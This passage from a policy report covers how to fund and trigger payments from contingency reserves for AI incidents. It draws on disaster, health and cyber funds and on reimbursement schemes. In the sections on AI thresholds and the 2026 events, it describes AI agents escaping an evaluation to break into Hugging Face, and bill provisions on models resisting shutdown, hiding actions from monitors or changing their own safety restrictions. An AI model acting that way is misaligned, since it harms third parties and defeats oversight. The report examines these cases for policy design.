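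On 6 March, the judge noted in *Order to Enforce the Court's Summary Judgment Order* (Stearns, 2026) that the BRIC money was still in its account and that FEMA had not carried out several parts of his ruling. He ordered the agency to invite new applications within 21 days. According to Smart Cities Dive, he also accepted that layoffs, a budget freeze and a change of secretary had contributed to the delay. FEMA said it would resume work on existing awards only when a lapse in its department's funding ended, WHQR reported in *After multiple court orders, FEMA says it plans to reinstate climate resiliency* (2026). The grant money was available all along, but FEMA lacked some of the staff and annual funding it needed to distribute it.

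FEMA opened applications for $1 billion on 25 March, with 120 days to apply and new rules that ended funding for mitigation planning. BRIC was legally in force by October 2026, but that month Congress's auditors reported 11 months without an award and review times of seven to nine months, according to Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026). At that pace, an application submitted in late July 2026 would not lead to an award until at least February 2027, almost two years after the cancellation.

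### Testing the rules against the cases

People who want to protect preparedness money usually propose some combination of six rules. The table shows how each fared.

| Rule | Wildfire | Zika | BRIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Did not stop transfers | Did not stop the transfer | Kept the money identifiable |
| Limits on transfers | Delayed borrowing until the reserve was empty | Did not stop the transfer | A court order kept the money in place |
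| Automatic repayment | None; Congress repaid about 80% from 1999 to 2003 | None; Congress repaid everything months later | Not relevant |
| Multi-year money | Left balances that agencies and Congress could take | Left Ebola money that covered most of the transfer | The money outlasted the freeze |
| Reserve large enough for bad years | Missing under FLAME, present since 2020 | Missing | Congress refills the fund, but not always in time |
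| Percentage set-aside | None | None | Supplied money but could not make FEMA spend it |

Preparedness and response need separate accounts, because nobody can notice a transfer between two purposes that share a budget line. But separate accounts achieve little on their own. CDC redirected part of the preparedness grant money within weeks, even though the grants had a stated purpose and recipients who were counting on them.

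Limits on transfers fail if the response has no other money. Officials facing a large fire will find a way around the limit, or the legislature will provide one, and most people would want them to. The ban in the FLAME Act was reasonable, but Congress paired it with a reserve that could not cover an ordinary bad year. In 2018 Congress provided a much larger reserve and left the agencies' transfer powers alone, and borrowing appears to have stopped anyway. If only one rule is possible, a reserve is a better choice than a limit on transfers.

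The size of the reserve should depend more on what bad years cost than on the average. Suppose an agency has no incidents for four years and one costing $90 million in the fifth. Its average cost is $18 million a year, and a reserve of that size would cover a fifth of the incident's cost. Wildfire costs vary much less from year to year, and budgeting for the average still left the Forest Service short of money.

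None of the three programmes had automatic repayment, by which the legislature would commit in advance to return borrowed money. The FLAME Act required the agencies to ask Congress promptly for more money, but it did not oblige Congress to agree. Automatic repayment would have returned the $424 million that the Forest Service borrowed between fiscal 2002 and 2008, which Congress had still not repaid by 2017. It would not have prevented most of the disruption, because delays did damage even when Congress repaid nearly everything, as it did for the agencies' borrowing from 1999 to 2001 and for the money borrowed from the Zika grants. Repayment within a month might avoid that damage, because a manager could then keep a contract or a post open.

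Multi-year money helps an agency plan, but it can also leave an unspent balance that others may take. When the Forest Service and Interior chose which programmes to borrow from, they looked for those with large unspent balances, because those could wait. Slow, careful preparedness projects often have such balances. A legislature can also take unspent money, as Congress did when it reclaimed $400 million of wildfire funding after a low-cost season. Multi-year money therefore needs rules against both transferring and cancelling the balance.

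A percentage set-aside gives preparedness a share of spending that politicians already find easy to approve. But it provides the most money just after disasters and the least after a long quiet period, when staff may be leaving and attention has moved on. If the rule sets aside "up to" a percentage, with no minimum, the amount is also decided by officials who might prefer to spend the money on something else.

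### Why a ring-fence did not save BRIC

BRIC had more protection than the other two programmes. Congress had created it by law and given it a funding source and extra money, and a court prevented the government from spending that money elsewhere. These protections kept the money ring-fenced, and it was still there in March 2026, but Aberdeen and Hoquiam still had no federal help with their levees.

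A rule against transfers only restricts where money may go. An official can still stop a programme by leaving its money unspent, declining to approve applications and letting the staff leave. Even the ruling in BRIC's favour left FEMA considerable freedom. NJ Spotlight News' *Will NJ towns get disputed federal funds to prep for weather disasters?* (2025) reported that the states had not asked the court to order any particular grant, or to stop FEMA from later replacing BRIC with a different mitigation programme. Congress could also abolish the programme.

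To protect a preparedness programme from cancellation, the law has to require the agency to act. It can set a minimum amount that the agency must commit each year and a deadline for committing it. It can also require the agency to publish regular figures, so that a freeze becomes visible within weeks. FEMA must already publish monthly reports on the Disaster Relief Fund, including spending by state and event. A similar report for BRIC, showing applications received, awards made and staff in post, would have made it harder to claim that the programme was merely under evaluation.

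Someone must also be able to enforce the duty. The states could sue because they stood to receive the grants, and their lawsuit probably saved the programme. Even with a clear win in court, getting a new application round took more than eight months.

### Rules for a small AI institute

An AI institute needs different rules from the Forest Service because its budget is much smaller. The Forest Service had a budget of about $5 billion in 2015, so it could cover that year's whole gap by taking $700 million from its programmes. If the government had to pay for an investigation as expensive as OpenAI's review of its agents, at $500,000 a day, CAISI's entire $10 million appropriation would cover 20 days.

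Taking a smaller part of the budget would help just as little. If the Commerce Department moved 20% of CAISI's appropriation to the investigation, the $2 million would pay for four days of it. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per employee, the same sum would pay almost six people for a year, in an organisation that could afford fewer than 30. A complete ban on moving money out of the institute is therefore easier to justify than it would be for a large agency, because the ban would hardly weaken the response. The institute should still be able to lend staff, provided it keeps the minimum number required to continue testing.

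The ban would need to be backed by a reserve outside the institute's budget. Otherwise Congress could repeat the mistake it made with FLAME by raising CAISI's appropriation to $20 million, labeling $8 million of it an emergency reserve and claiming to have funded both purposes. CAISI would then have $12 million for its ordinary work, and the reserve would cover 16 days of a large investigation. A reserve shared across government could be much larger and pay for incidents in several fields. Whether the money arrived in time would depend on the rules for releasing it.

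Multi-year funding matters here mainly because it helps the institute keep staff. AISI's four-year plan provides it but doesn't firmly guarantee it. A stronger rule would let the institute carry forward unspent money up to a limit, perhaps a quarter of its annual budget, and stop the finance ministry from reclaiming that money. A limit is sensible because a growing balance suggests that the institute can't hire the people it has money for.

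Even with a ban on transfers, the institute would still face costs such as overtime and temporary replacements for staff it lends. The reserve should repay these costs automatically, and because the sums would be small, it could do so monthly without much argument. If repayment took seven months, roughly as long as it took with Zika, the institute would be better off refusing to lend staff.

Setting aside a percentage of incident spending could supplement CAISI's regular appropriation. If the government spent $90 million on an incident, a 6% set-aside would give CAISI $5.4 million, over half of its current appropriation, when it had the most to learn. Because the money might not come again for ten years, CAISI should spend it on analysing the incident, building new tests from it and training outside specialists for the next one.

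Protecting against cancellation is harder. Ministers could shrink or close AISI without moving any money improperly. The bill to establish CAISI in law would help, especially if Congress added duties with deadlines, such as testing each major new model within a set number of weeks and reporting every month on posts filled and tests completed. But an institute that mostly tests models has few grant recipients and no obvious equivalent of the twenty states that sued over BRIC. If a future administration stopped the tests, legislators would be the most likely to object, and they would need the monthly reports to notice in time.

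## How contingency funds are filled, triggered and spent

A reserve outside an AI institute's budget protects preparedness only if it is funded and someone can release the money in time. The five public funds in the table differ most in what has to happen before anyone can spend the money.

| Fund | Who fills it | What releases the money |
|---|---|---|
| US Cyber Response and Recovery Fund | Congress | A declaration by the Secretary of Homeland Security |
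| Contingency Fund for Emergencies of the World Health Organization (WHO) | Donors, mostly governments | The judgement of WHO officials |
| The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (closed in 2021) | Investors, for the part that paid out over COVID-19 | Numerical conditions on the spread of a disease |
| US Public Health Emergency Fund | Congress, in theory | A declaration by the health secretary |
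| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | The EU budget | A request for help, which officials assess |

### Filling a fund before anyone needs it

Congress created the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund in November 2021, eight months after it passed special funding to respond to the SolarWinds breach. It approved five yearly instalments of $20 million in advance, for fiscal 2022 to 2026, so the fund did not depend on a new vote in years with few incidents. An inspector general receives $50,000 of each instalment for oversight, according to OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund*, a web page that reproduces the White House budget office's spending instructions. After those deductions, $99.75 million remains over the five years.

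The Public Health Emergency Fund has a legal basis and a trigger but hardly any money. Congress had left it almost empty by the time Zika arrived in 2016, which is partly why the White House had to take money from other programmes.

According to the World Bank (2020), the Ebola crisis of 2014 showed how hard it was to raise money quickly during an outbreak, and in 2016 the Bank launched its pandemic facility as an extra source of finance for the poorest countries. The Bank turned to investors, who bought pandemic bonds that paid interest but cost them some or all of their money if a disease spread far enough. With this arrangement, a government doesn't have to keep millions in an idle account. But investors will accept it only if the conditions for losing their money are precise, so the facility had to rely on numbers instead of an official's opinion.

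### Waiting for a declaration

The Secretary of Homeland Security opens the cyber fund by declaring a significant incident. The secretary must first decide that one has occurred or is likely to occur imminently, and that other available resources are probably insufficient. Title 6 of the US Code, *Domestic Security*, defines a significant incident as one likely to harm national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety. The secretary has to consult the National Cyber Director and can't delegate the decision. The declaration must appear in the Federal Register within 72 hours. It lasts for up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it.

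The government committed nothing from the fund in its first four years. In its fiscal 2027 budget, the White House (2026) recorded $80 million unspent on 30 September 2025. To the nearest million, that equals all the instalments the fund had received by then. The White House forecast $20 million of commitments in fiscal 2026, for advisory services, and none in fiscal 2027.

The requirement that other resources be insufficient may explain much of this. The federal cyber-defence agency, which runs the fund, had about $2.4 billion for operations in fiscal 2026, and a yearly instalment is less than 1% of that. A secretary would struggle to argue that the agency could not cope without another $20 million. Making a declaration also means admitting in public that the agency needs help.

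Paperwork could also have caused a delay. In fiscal 2023, the agency had to wait five business days after the Department of Homeland Security gave the budget office a final plan for running the fund before it could use the money, according to OpenOMB. The budget office dropped this condition from its fiscal 2026 instructions. Asking for a plan is reasonable, but five business days is too long to wait in an emergency, so officials need to finish the plan before an incident.

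### Letting officials decide

WHO officials can release money from their contingency fund without waiting for a formal declaration, and often do so within 24 hours, according to WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)*. On 15 May 2026, they released $500,000 to fight Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, two days before the epidemic was declared a global emergency. On 19 May, they released another $3.4 million for Congo and Uganda. Earlier that month, they spent $50,000 to investigate an undiagnosed respiratory illness in Cape Verde.

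The Cape Verde payment is the most useful precedent for AI. Nobody knew what the illness was, so it could not have met a threshold for deaths or damage. An AI incident can be similarly unclear in its early stages. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff didn't know how serious their alert was, and an outside agency would have known less.

Discretion has its own weaknesses. Officials may favour the emergencies that donors care about. They may also approve requests too easily, because refusing one that later proves justified harms a career more than wasting $50,000. WHO limits the money lost to such mistakes by keeping payments small. In 2025 it released nearly $30 million for 24 emergencies, or about $1.2 million each. The fund can therefore cover only the first days of an emergency, and others have to pay for the rest.

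### Letting numbers decide

The World Bank's facility could pay for COVID-19 only after several conditions were met, including that at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began and that cases were growing fast enough. The growth condition was the last to be met, on 31 March 2020, according to Artemis' *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m*.

On 27 April, the facility's steering body allocated the $195.84 million to 64 countries (World Bank, *PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low-income countries*, 2020), an average of about $3.1 million each. All of the money had reached them by 30 September, six months after the final condition was met.

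The facility was slower than the World Bank's ordinary lending. The Bank announced a first package of up to $14 billion on 3 March, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020). The package came eight weeks before the facility's allocation and was about 70 times as large. The bonds already had a poor reputation because some of the facility's instruments had not paid out during the 2018 Ebola epidemic, according to Profit's *World Bank pandemic bonds will funnel $196m to 64 poor countries* (2020).

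Reported cases in the poorest countries rose more than sevenfold, from 4,653 when the final condition turned positive to 35,195 by 24 April. The early count was probably too low, because a country that can test few people will report few cases however fast the disease is spreading. The timing of the payout can be defended on the grounds that the pandemic reached these countries late. They had only 0.62% of all reported cases when the final condition turned positive, and Artemis suggested that the money might still arrive in time to make a significant contribution.

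A numerical trigger protects against politics because no minister can refuse to pay once the threshold is met. But whoever sets the trigger has to guess years in advance what the emergency will look like. The facility paid late for the largest pandemic in a century, even though epidemiologists had centuries of outbreaks to guide them. Predicting what an AI emergency will look like would be much harder.

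Some of the numbers that could trigger AI funding would also be easy for developers to influence. A government could, for example, release money once a developer had notified 50 organisations of suspicious activity. OpenAI had notified more than 100 by late September 2026, but it decided whom to notify and when. A developer could send more notices to obtain public money, or fewer to avoid attention.

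### What the money may buy

After a declaration, the cyber fund can pay for work such as analysing malware, searching networks for intruders and fixing weaknesses. Public and private victims can receive this help free or on condition that they repay the cost. They can also receive grants for hardware and software, including upgrades that will outlast the incident, so some of the money can go to preparedness.

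Even before a declaration, the secretary can spend from the fund to arrange extra resources, including standby contracts with private incident responders. The government could therefore have used part of the idle $80 million to build a roster of extra responders for cyberattacks, including those carried out with AI.

The EU's scheme centres on advance contracts. The EU has put €36 million into its Cybersecurity Reserve, according to *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025), a leaflet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under EU Regulation 2025/38, private security firms provide the response services, and some of them commit their services in advance. A national authority that wants help must first do what it can itself and describe those efforts in its request. It must receive an answer within 48 hours. Officials assessing requests consider the severity of the incident, the kind of organisation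 affected and the risk of it spreading to other countries.

Article 14 of the regulation requires that services a firm has committed can be converted into preparedness services related to incident prevention and response if no incident requires them. Article 17 requires each firm to state its conversion terms in its bid, and gives exercises and training as examples of these preparedness services.

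If a firm commits 1,000 expert days for a year and incidents use 300, the clause means hospitals and power companies could use the other 700 for exercises run by the people who would help them in a real attack. Without the clause, the EU would have paid for those 700 days and not used them.

Choosing when to convert the days is difficult. If the managers convert all 700 in June, they will have none left for an attack in November. If they wait until the last week of December, the firm can't deliver 700 days of training in time. A contract could release some days for training each quarter while keeping, say, 200 until the end of the year. It could also let the firm deliver the remaining training in the first months of the next year.

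The clause moves resources from response to preparedness, the reverse of what happened at the Forest Service. But a government should not rely on the clause for basic preparedness, because a year full of attacks would leave no days to convert. The EU regulation provides separate grants for testing, exercises and training, so the converted days supplement those grants.

The agency does not disclose which services countries have used, so it is hard to judge how well the clause works. Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine* reports only that Moldova was the first country outside the EU to benefit from the reserve.

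A conversion clause would be even more valuable for an AI fund, because AI investigators need regular practice on current models. A specialist who spends a year on standby without that practice may be out of date by the time an incident happens.

### Refilling, and money that expires

WHO depends on donors to refill its fund, and they have given less since the pandemic. Contributions fell from a peak of $80.0 million in 2022 to $10.6 million in 2025, according to WHO's list of contributors. In 2025 the fund paid out almost three times as much as it received, according to its annual report. Norway gave $4.9 million, nearly half of that year's contributions, so a single government's decision could have nearly halved the fund's income.

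Donors gave or pledged more than $17 million to WHO's emergency contingency fund in the first half of 2026, while WHO released more than $10 million from it. Even so, the mid-year update *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2026) describes the balance as "critically low". Fast payouts drain a fund quickly, and donors have less reason to refill it once the emergency is over. A levy, such as the tax that supports the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, can bring in money without a new appeal each time.

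The US cyber fund could instead lose unspent money when its balance expires on 30 September 2028. About $80 million will lapse if the White House's forecast holds and no incident occurs. The legal powers that go with the fund expire six weeks later, under another part of Title 6. Congress has authorised further instalments of $20 million for fiscal 2027 and 2028, but the president's budget includes none for 2027.

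An expiry date suits a programme that spends money every year better than it suits a reserve against rare events. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any year, the chance of at least one in seven years is only 13%, so a fund that lasts seven years would most likely expire unused, however well Congress had designed it. A legislature could instead review the fund's rules every few years and let the balance carry over, perhaps adding no new money once the balance reaches a set limit.

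### AI thresholds that release no money

Several American bills and one state law define a serious AI incident or risk. They use these definitions to impose duties on developers or to let the government restrict a model, but none of the definitions releases money. A legislature that wanted a trigger for an AI fund would probably still start with them.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a model after any of the four events it defines as a "covered incident".

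- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

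Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a much higher threshold. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, a federal judge could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that imposes safety duties on frontier developers, has a similar clause. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the Frontier Act, another House bill, would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk".

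The trigger for releasing money from a fund should be much easier to meet than the trigger for ordering a model shut down. A high threshold makes sense for shutdown orders because a mistaken one could cost a company and its customers a great deal. Releasing $500,000 by mistake costs only that amount, and some of it buys practice for the responders.

Thresholds based on past damage would also release money too late. OpenAI's review of its agents' activity, at $500,000 a day, would take 200 days to cost $100 million and about five and a half years to cost $1 billion. Anthropic's draft avoids the wait by counting imminent threats, but someone must then predict the damage. The reporting deadlines are also long. The AI Kill Switch Act would give developers 15 days to report an incident, and Anthropic's draft would give independent evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent threat.

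The events in the AI Kill Switch Act that concern a model's behaviour are more promising as funding triggers because they can occur before anyone is hurt, but they would need a minimum level of severity. Read literally, the event involving an unintended goal could include an office assistant reorganising the wrong folder. The bill also covers only systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power. That limit exempts small companies from regulation, but a response fund should be able to pay when a model that was cheaper to train does the damage.

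### Two events of 2026

The following two incidents were serious enough to test these triggers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, describes the shutdowns. The table shows how each trigger would probably have applied.

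| Possible trigger | Hugging Face intrusion | PHP shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct | Probably not met | Damage unknown, and finding flaws may have been intended |
| Specified loss-of-control behaviour | Met, unless the exclusion for testing applies | Not met |
| Imminent threat of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Probably not met | Possibly met, through the threat of cyberattacks |
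| Declaration under the US cyber fund | Doubtful, because OpenAI could pay for its own review | Plausible |
| Officials' judgement, as at WHO | Met | Met |

The AI Kill Switch Act was written to address events like the Hugging Face intrusion, since its sponsors introduced it within days of OpenAI's disclosure. But the bill excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Anadolu Agency points out that the intrusion might therefore not have triggered it. Arguably the red-teaming exclusion would not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment when they entered another company's systems. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a developer's lawyers could argue that the intrusion was still excluded.

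The exclusion is meant to let developers provoke bad behaviour in tests without reporting each case. But Hugging Face had to deal with the same intrusion whether or not OpenAI called it a test. A fund could serve the same purpose with a narrower rule that excludes testing only while its effects stay inside the developer's own systems.

The PHP shutdowns show a different gap. The danger was that criminals would exploit the flaws before website owners could fix them. As far as anyone has reported, no AI system escaped or disobeyed, and shutting down a model would not have repaired the websites. The cost was also spread widely. If 200,000 owners each lost $500, the total would be $100 million, but no official could have added that up on the day.

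The existing cyber fund fits the PHP case better than any of the AI thresholds. Its trigger covers incidents likely to occur imminently, and the fund can pay to find and fix weaknesses regardless of who discovered them. The secretary would still have had to show that other resources were insufficient, a claim that is more believable when thousands of organisations need help at once. A government with a working cyber fund should probably use it for events like this one, and keep an AI fund for cases where responders have to investigate or contain an AI system.

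### Whether an AI incident could qualify as a disaster

American officials could also try to use the Stafford Act, the main law on federal disaster aid, which gives access to the Disaster Relief Fund. The president can declare either an emergency or a major disaster under the act, and an AI incident could more easily qualify as an emergency.

The act defines an emergency as any occasion when the president determines that state and local governments need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe. It does not restrict the cause, so an AI-enabled attack that cut off power to several cities would qualify, and a credible threat of one might too. A governor normally has to request the declaration, but the president can declare an emergency without a request when the federal government has the main responsibility.

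A major disaster brings more kinds of aid, including money for long-term rebuilding, but has a narrower definition. It must be a natural catastrophe or, regardless of cause, a fire, flood or explosion. A flood would therefore qualify if an AI system caused it by opening the gates of a dam, but the loss would not if an AI system wiped a large bank's records, even if it were far greater. A pathogen that someone had made with an AI model's help would be a hard case. The president approved major disaster declarations for every state because of COVID-19 in 2020, which sets a precedent for disease, but a deliberate release would be difficult to describe as natural.

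Even a successful declaration would leave much of the AI response unfunded. Stafford Act aid is meant mainly for state and local governments and for people who have suffered losses. It could cover the physical consequences of an AI failure, such as the need for emergency shelters and generators after an AI-enabled attack on the power grid, but it is poorly suited to addressing the failure itself, which may require paying specialists to examine a developer's records. It probably would not have helped with either the Hugging Face intrusion or the PHP flaws.

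### Designing a trigger for an AI fund

A workable AI fund could combine quick discretionary releases, like WHO's, with a formal declaration, like the cyber fund's. Suppose the head of an AI institute could release up to $500,000 within 24 hours of a credible report, without establishing the cause, the damage or who was at fault. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 a year per employee, that would pay 17 specialists for a month. If the head released the full amount 12 times in a year and 10 of the reports proved harmless, the false alarms would cost $5 million, and an $80 million fund could cover 16 years of them.

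Larger sums should require a declaration, under a modified version of the cyber fund's test. Most importantly, the rule that other resources must be insufficient should not count money that the law reserves for preparedness. Otherwise, the secretary may have to exhaust the preparedness budget before opening the reserve, and the trigger would cause the borrowing that the reserve was meant to prevent.

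The law could also name a few events that always count as significant, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights, a model copying itself to outside computers, or a model resisting a shutdown. Officials could then discuss how much money was needed without first debating whether the event qualified. The Institute for Security and Technology's graded scale could help set the amount, with a low ceiling for isolated incidents and a much higher one if control mechanisms have broken down.

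The homeland security secretary serves at the president's pleasure and might hesitate to declare a loss-of-control emergency, whatever the evidence. In September 2026, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. The law could give the institute's head a limited second release, of perhaps $5 million, if the secretary neither declared an emergency nor refused in writing within 48 hours. The secretary could still refuse, but would have to give reasons that Congress could read.

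## How responders are reimbursed after an incident

After a government opens a contingency fund, it must still decide who gets the money. Other agencies, councils and victims do much of the work in an emergency, and they pay their own costs first and then claim reimbursement. The United States, England and Australia have handled such claims for decades. Each country reimburses a different part of the cost, and the part responders must cover themselves affects how well they prepare.

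### How FEMA repays agencies and states

FEMA relies on other federal agencies for much of the work after a disaster. It directs them through mission assignments, which are work orders that state the task, the deadline and the most FEMA will pay.

1. The state asks FEMA for help with work it cannot do itself.
2. FEMA picks a suitable agency, such as the Army Corps of Engineers, and issues the assignment.
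3. The agency clears the roads with its own staff and contractors.
4. The agency bills FEMA, with records of what it spent, and FEMA pays from the Disaster Relief Fund.

Federal regulations let an agency that assists FEMA bill it for overtime and travel by permanent staff, the wages of temporary staff, contracts and supplies. The agency generally keeps paying the ordinary salaries of its permanent staff, much as under Australia's animal-disease agreement. It takes little financial risk because it knows in advance which costs FEMA will cover and up to what limit. A fund for AI incidents could work the same way if the costs and the limit were agreed before CAISI lent it any specialists.

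Under the Stafford Act, the federal government normally reimburses states and local governments for at least 75% of their eligible costs. A county has to show that the disaster made the work necessary, that the work was its legal responsibility and that the price was reasonable. FEMA pays the state, which passes the money on to the county.

Reimbursement often covers a smaller share of total spending than the stated percentage. Suppose a county spends $4 million on emergency work after a flood, including $1 million in ordinary wages that do not qualify. At 75% of the remaining $3 million, the reimbursement is $2.25 million, or 56% of what the county spent. The state and the county have to pay the other $1.75 million.

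Presidents can raise the federal share after the event, as President Biden did in 2021, when he increased it to 100% for COVID-19 costs. An increase helps states that have run out of money, but states that expect one have less reason to prepare.

The Stafford Act also limits federal aid for a single emergency, the category an AI incident would fit most easily, to $5 million unless the president decides that more is needed. OpenAI spends that much on reviewing its agents in about ten days.

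### The Bellwin scheme and one council's claim

Under England's Bellwin scheme, a council pays the first part of the cost of responding to an emergency and central government repays the rest. The scheme's legal basis is section 155 of the Local Government and Housing Act 1989. Ministers decide after each emergency whether to open the scheme, so no council can count on a payment. If they open it, a council can claim for immediate action to protect life or property, or to prevent suffering or severe inconvenience. It cannot claim for ordinary wages, lasting improvements or losses that insurance would normally cover.

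The council normally pays eligible costs up to 0.2% of its annual revenue budget, and the government pays the rest. The table shows an example claim for a fictional council with a budget of £250 million.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total spending on a flood | £1,300,000 |
| Less ordinary wages | £200,000 |
| Less insurable damage | £100,000 |
| Eligible spending | £1,000,000 |
| Less threshold (0.2% of £250 million) | £500,000 |
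| Grant | £500,000 |

The council bears £800,000 of the £1.3 million. The threshold applies to the whole financial year, so if a second flood that winter led to £300,000 of eligible spending and ministers opened the scheme again, the government would refund all of that spending. A council with a budget of £600 million would have a threshold of £1.2 million and would get nothing for the first flood, because larger councils are expected to absorb larger losses.

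A threshold encourages preparation for small emergencies much more than for large ones. Suppose the council could have spent £100,000 on pumps and cut its eligible costs from £1 million to £700,000. It would still have paid its £500,000, so the Treasury would have gained the £300,000 saving and the council would have been £100,000 worse off. In a flood costing £400,000, the council would keep every pound it saved. AI preparedness needs the opposite incentive, because the main worry is rare, very large failures.

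A percentage share works only slightly better at the top end. With a 75% refund, the council would keep a quarter of the £300,000 saving, or £75,000, which is still less than the pumps cost. The government used to repay only 85% of costs above the Bellwin threshold, and under that rule the council would keep £45,000.

A council would probably struggle to use the scheme for an AI-enabled data breach, because it applies only to emergencies that destroy or endanger life or property. The council would have a better case if an attack had disabled the alarms that elderly residents use to call for help.

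### Splitting the bill with industry

The members of Australia's animal-disease agreement also decide in advance how much of the cost taxpayers will pay, by placing each disease in one of four categories.

| Category | Governments pay | Industry pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | Rabies |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | Foot-and-mouth disease |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | African swine fever |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | Equine influenza |

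Governments pay a larger share when a disease threatens human health or the wider economy, and industry pays a larger share when the damage falls mainly on producers. The federal government pays half of the government share, and the states and territories split the other half. If a category 2 outbreak cost $90 million, the federal government would pay $36 million, the states and territories would together pay $36 million, and industry would pay $18 million. If the same outbreak were in category 4, industry would pay $72 million.

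A livestock body is unlikely to have $18 million available when an outbreak begins, so the federal government can pay the industry's share at first. The industry then repays it through a levy on animals or their products, normally within about ten years. Ignoring interest, repaying $18 million over ten years takes $1.8 million a year. If farmers sold six million animals a year, the levy would be 30 cents per animal.

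The members also share the cost of compensating owners whose animals the authorities destroy. Owners receive the market value, and a later top-up if prices have risen by the time they are allowed to restock. State laws can deny payment to someone who concealed the disease. These rules give farmers a financial reason to report sick animals.

If these categories were applied directly to AI, a developer would owe least for its worst accidents, because the failures that most endanger the public would fall into category 1, where industry pays nothing. The categories divide costs by who benefits from the response, which is fair when a virus has arrived from abroad and no farmer is to blame. A government that copied the agreement for AI would need to add a test of fault, or at least charge the developer first and use the categories only for costs it could not recover.

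### Late payment, disputed claims and weak incentives

Reimbursement usually arrives late because someone has to check the claim. If an agency spends $1 million and waits nine months for its money, the delay costs it $45,000 at 6% annual interest. The greater danger is that the agency runs out of cash and stops work. The usual remedy is an advance. FEMA's programme guidance has allowed FEMA to pay half of its share of an estimated emergency cost before the full paperwork is ready. The agency may have to repay money if its final claim is smaller than the estimate, so advances suit costs that are easy to estimate, such as a signed contract with a forensic firm.

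Disputes over eligibility cause much of the delay, and an agreed list of costs can settle many of them before the event. It also helps to agree on prices. FEMA publishes hourly rates for equipment such as bulldozers, so a county can claim for the hours it used one without proving what each hour cost. An AI fund could set a similar rate for computer chips. At $3 per chip-hour, roughly the rate implied by OpenAI's review, running 1,000 chips for ten days would come to $720,000. The fund would have to update the rate often, because the price of computing changes much faster than the price of a bulldozer.

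Refunds also weaken the motive to prepare, just as the developer in the earlier example stopped buying preparedness once it expected a rescue. Besides setting thresholds, a government can make the refund depend on whether the claimant prepared. The Stafford Act provides for cutting the federal share to as little as 25% for a public building if the same kind of disaster has damaged it more than once in ten years and the owner failed to take suitable precautions. Since 2018, it has also allowed a share of up to 85% for states that have invested in readiness.

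An AI fund might pay 75% of eligible costs to an agency that had held an exercise within the past year and kept its logs for the agreed period, and 50% to any other agency. On $1 million of costs, the difference would be $250,000, which could easily pay for an exercise. But the agencies that do not meet these conditions will often be the poorest, and a town that expects a small reimbursement may hesitate to call for help. It would be safer to pay the higher rate for urgent containment and apply the reduction only to later costs.

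Reimbursement comes too late to help an organization that has no money on the first day of an incident. For a small organization, specialists are more useful than a refund, because it may not know whom to hire or be able to judge their work. The mission assignment is the best model here, since the federal government sends people and pays most or all of the cost.

### Who paid for the incidents of 2026

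OpenAI has paid for the review of its agents' activity, while its victims appear to have covered their own costs. A limited search of news coverage and official statements up to early December 2026 found no compensation payments and no reimbursement claims or cost estimates from victims, though any settlements could have been kept private.

Hugging Face investigated the July breach with GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it ran on its own systems. Commercial AI tools had refused to examine the attack code because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. GLM 5.2 reviewed more than 17,000 actions and helped contain the breach.

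Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. Jacobs explains that the computing power was for developers and researchers to build new defences. This made the request closer to a contribution to everyone's preparedness than to a refund of Hugging Face's costs. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI had not agreed to either demand by 27 July.

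Delangue told CNN that the two companies were having "good" talks and that he did not want to sue. According to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian account of the interview, he said that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers. If Hugging Face cannot afford to sue, a hospital or a small town could hardly do so. This is a strong argument for a fund that pays victims first and then tries to recover the money from the developer.

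The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September over the breach, arguing that OpenAI's practices diverted work and resources to dealing with the incident. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the group wants an injunction against further unauthorised access. Even a complete victory would therefore not repay Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI calls the case meritless.

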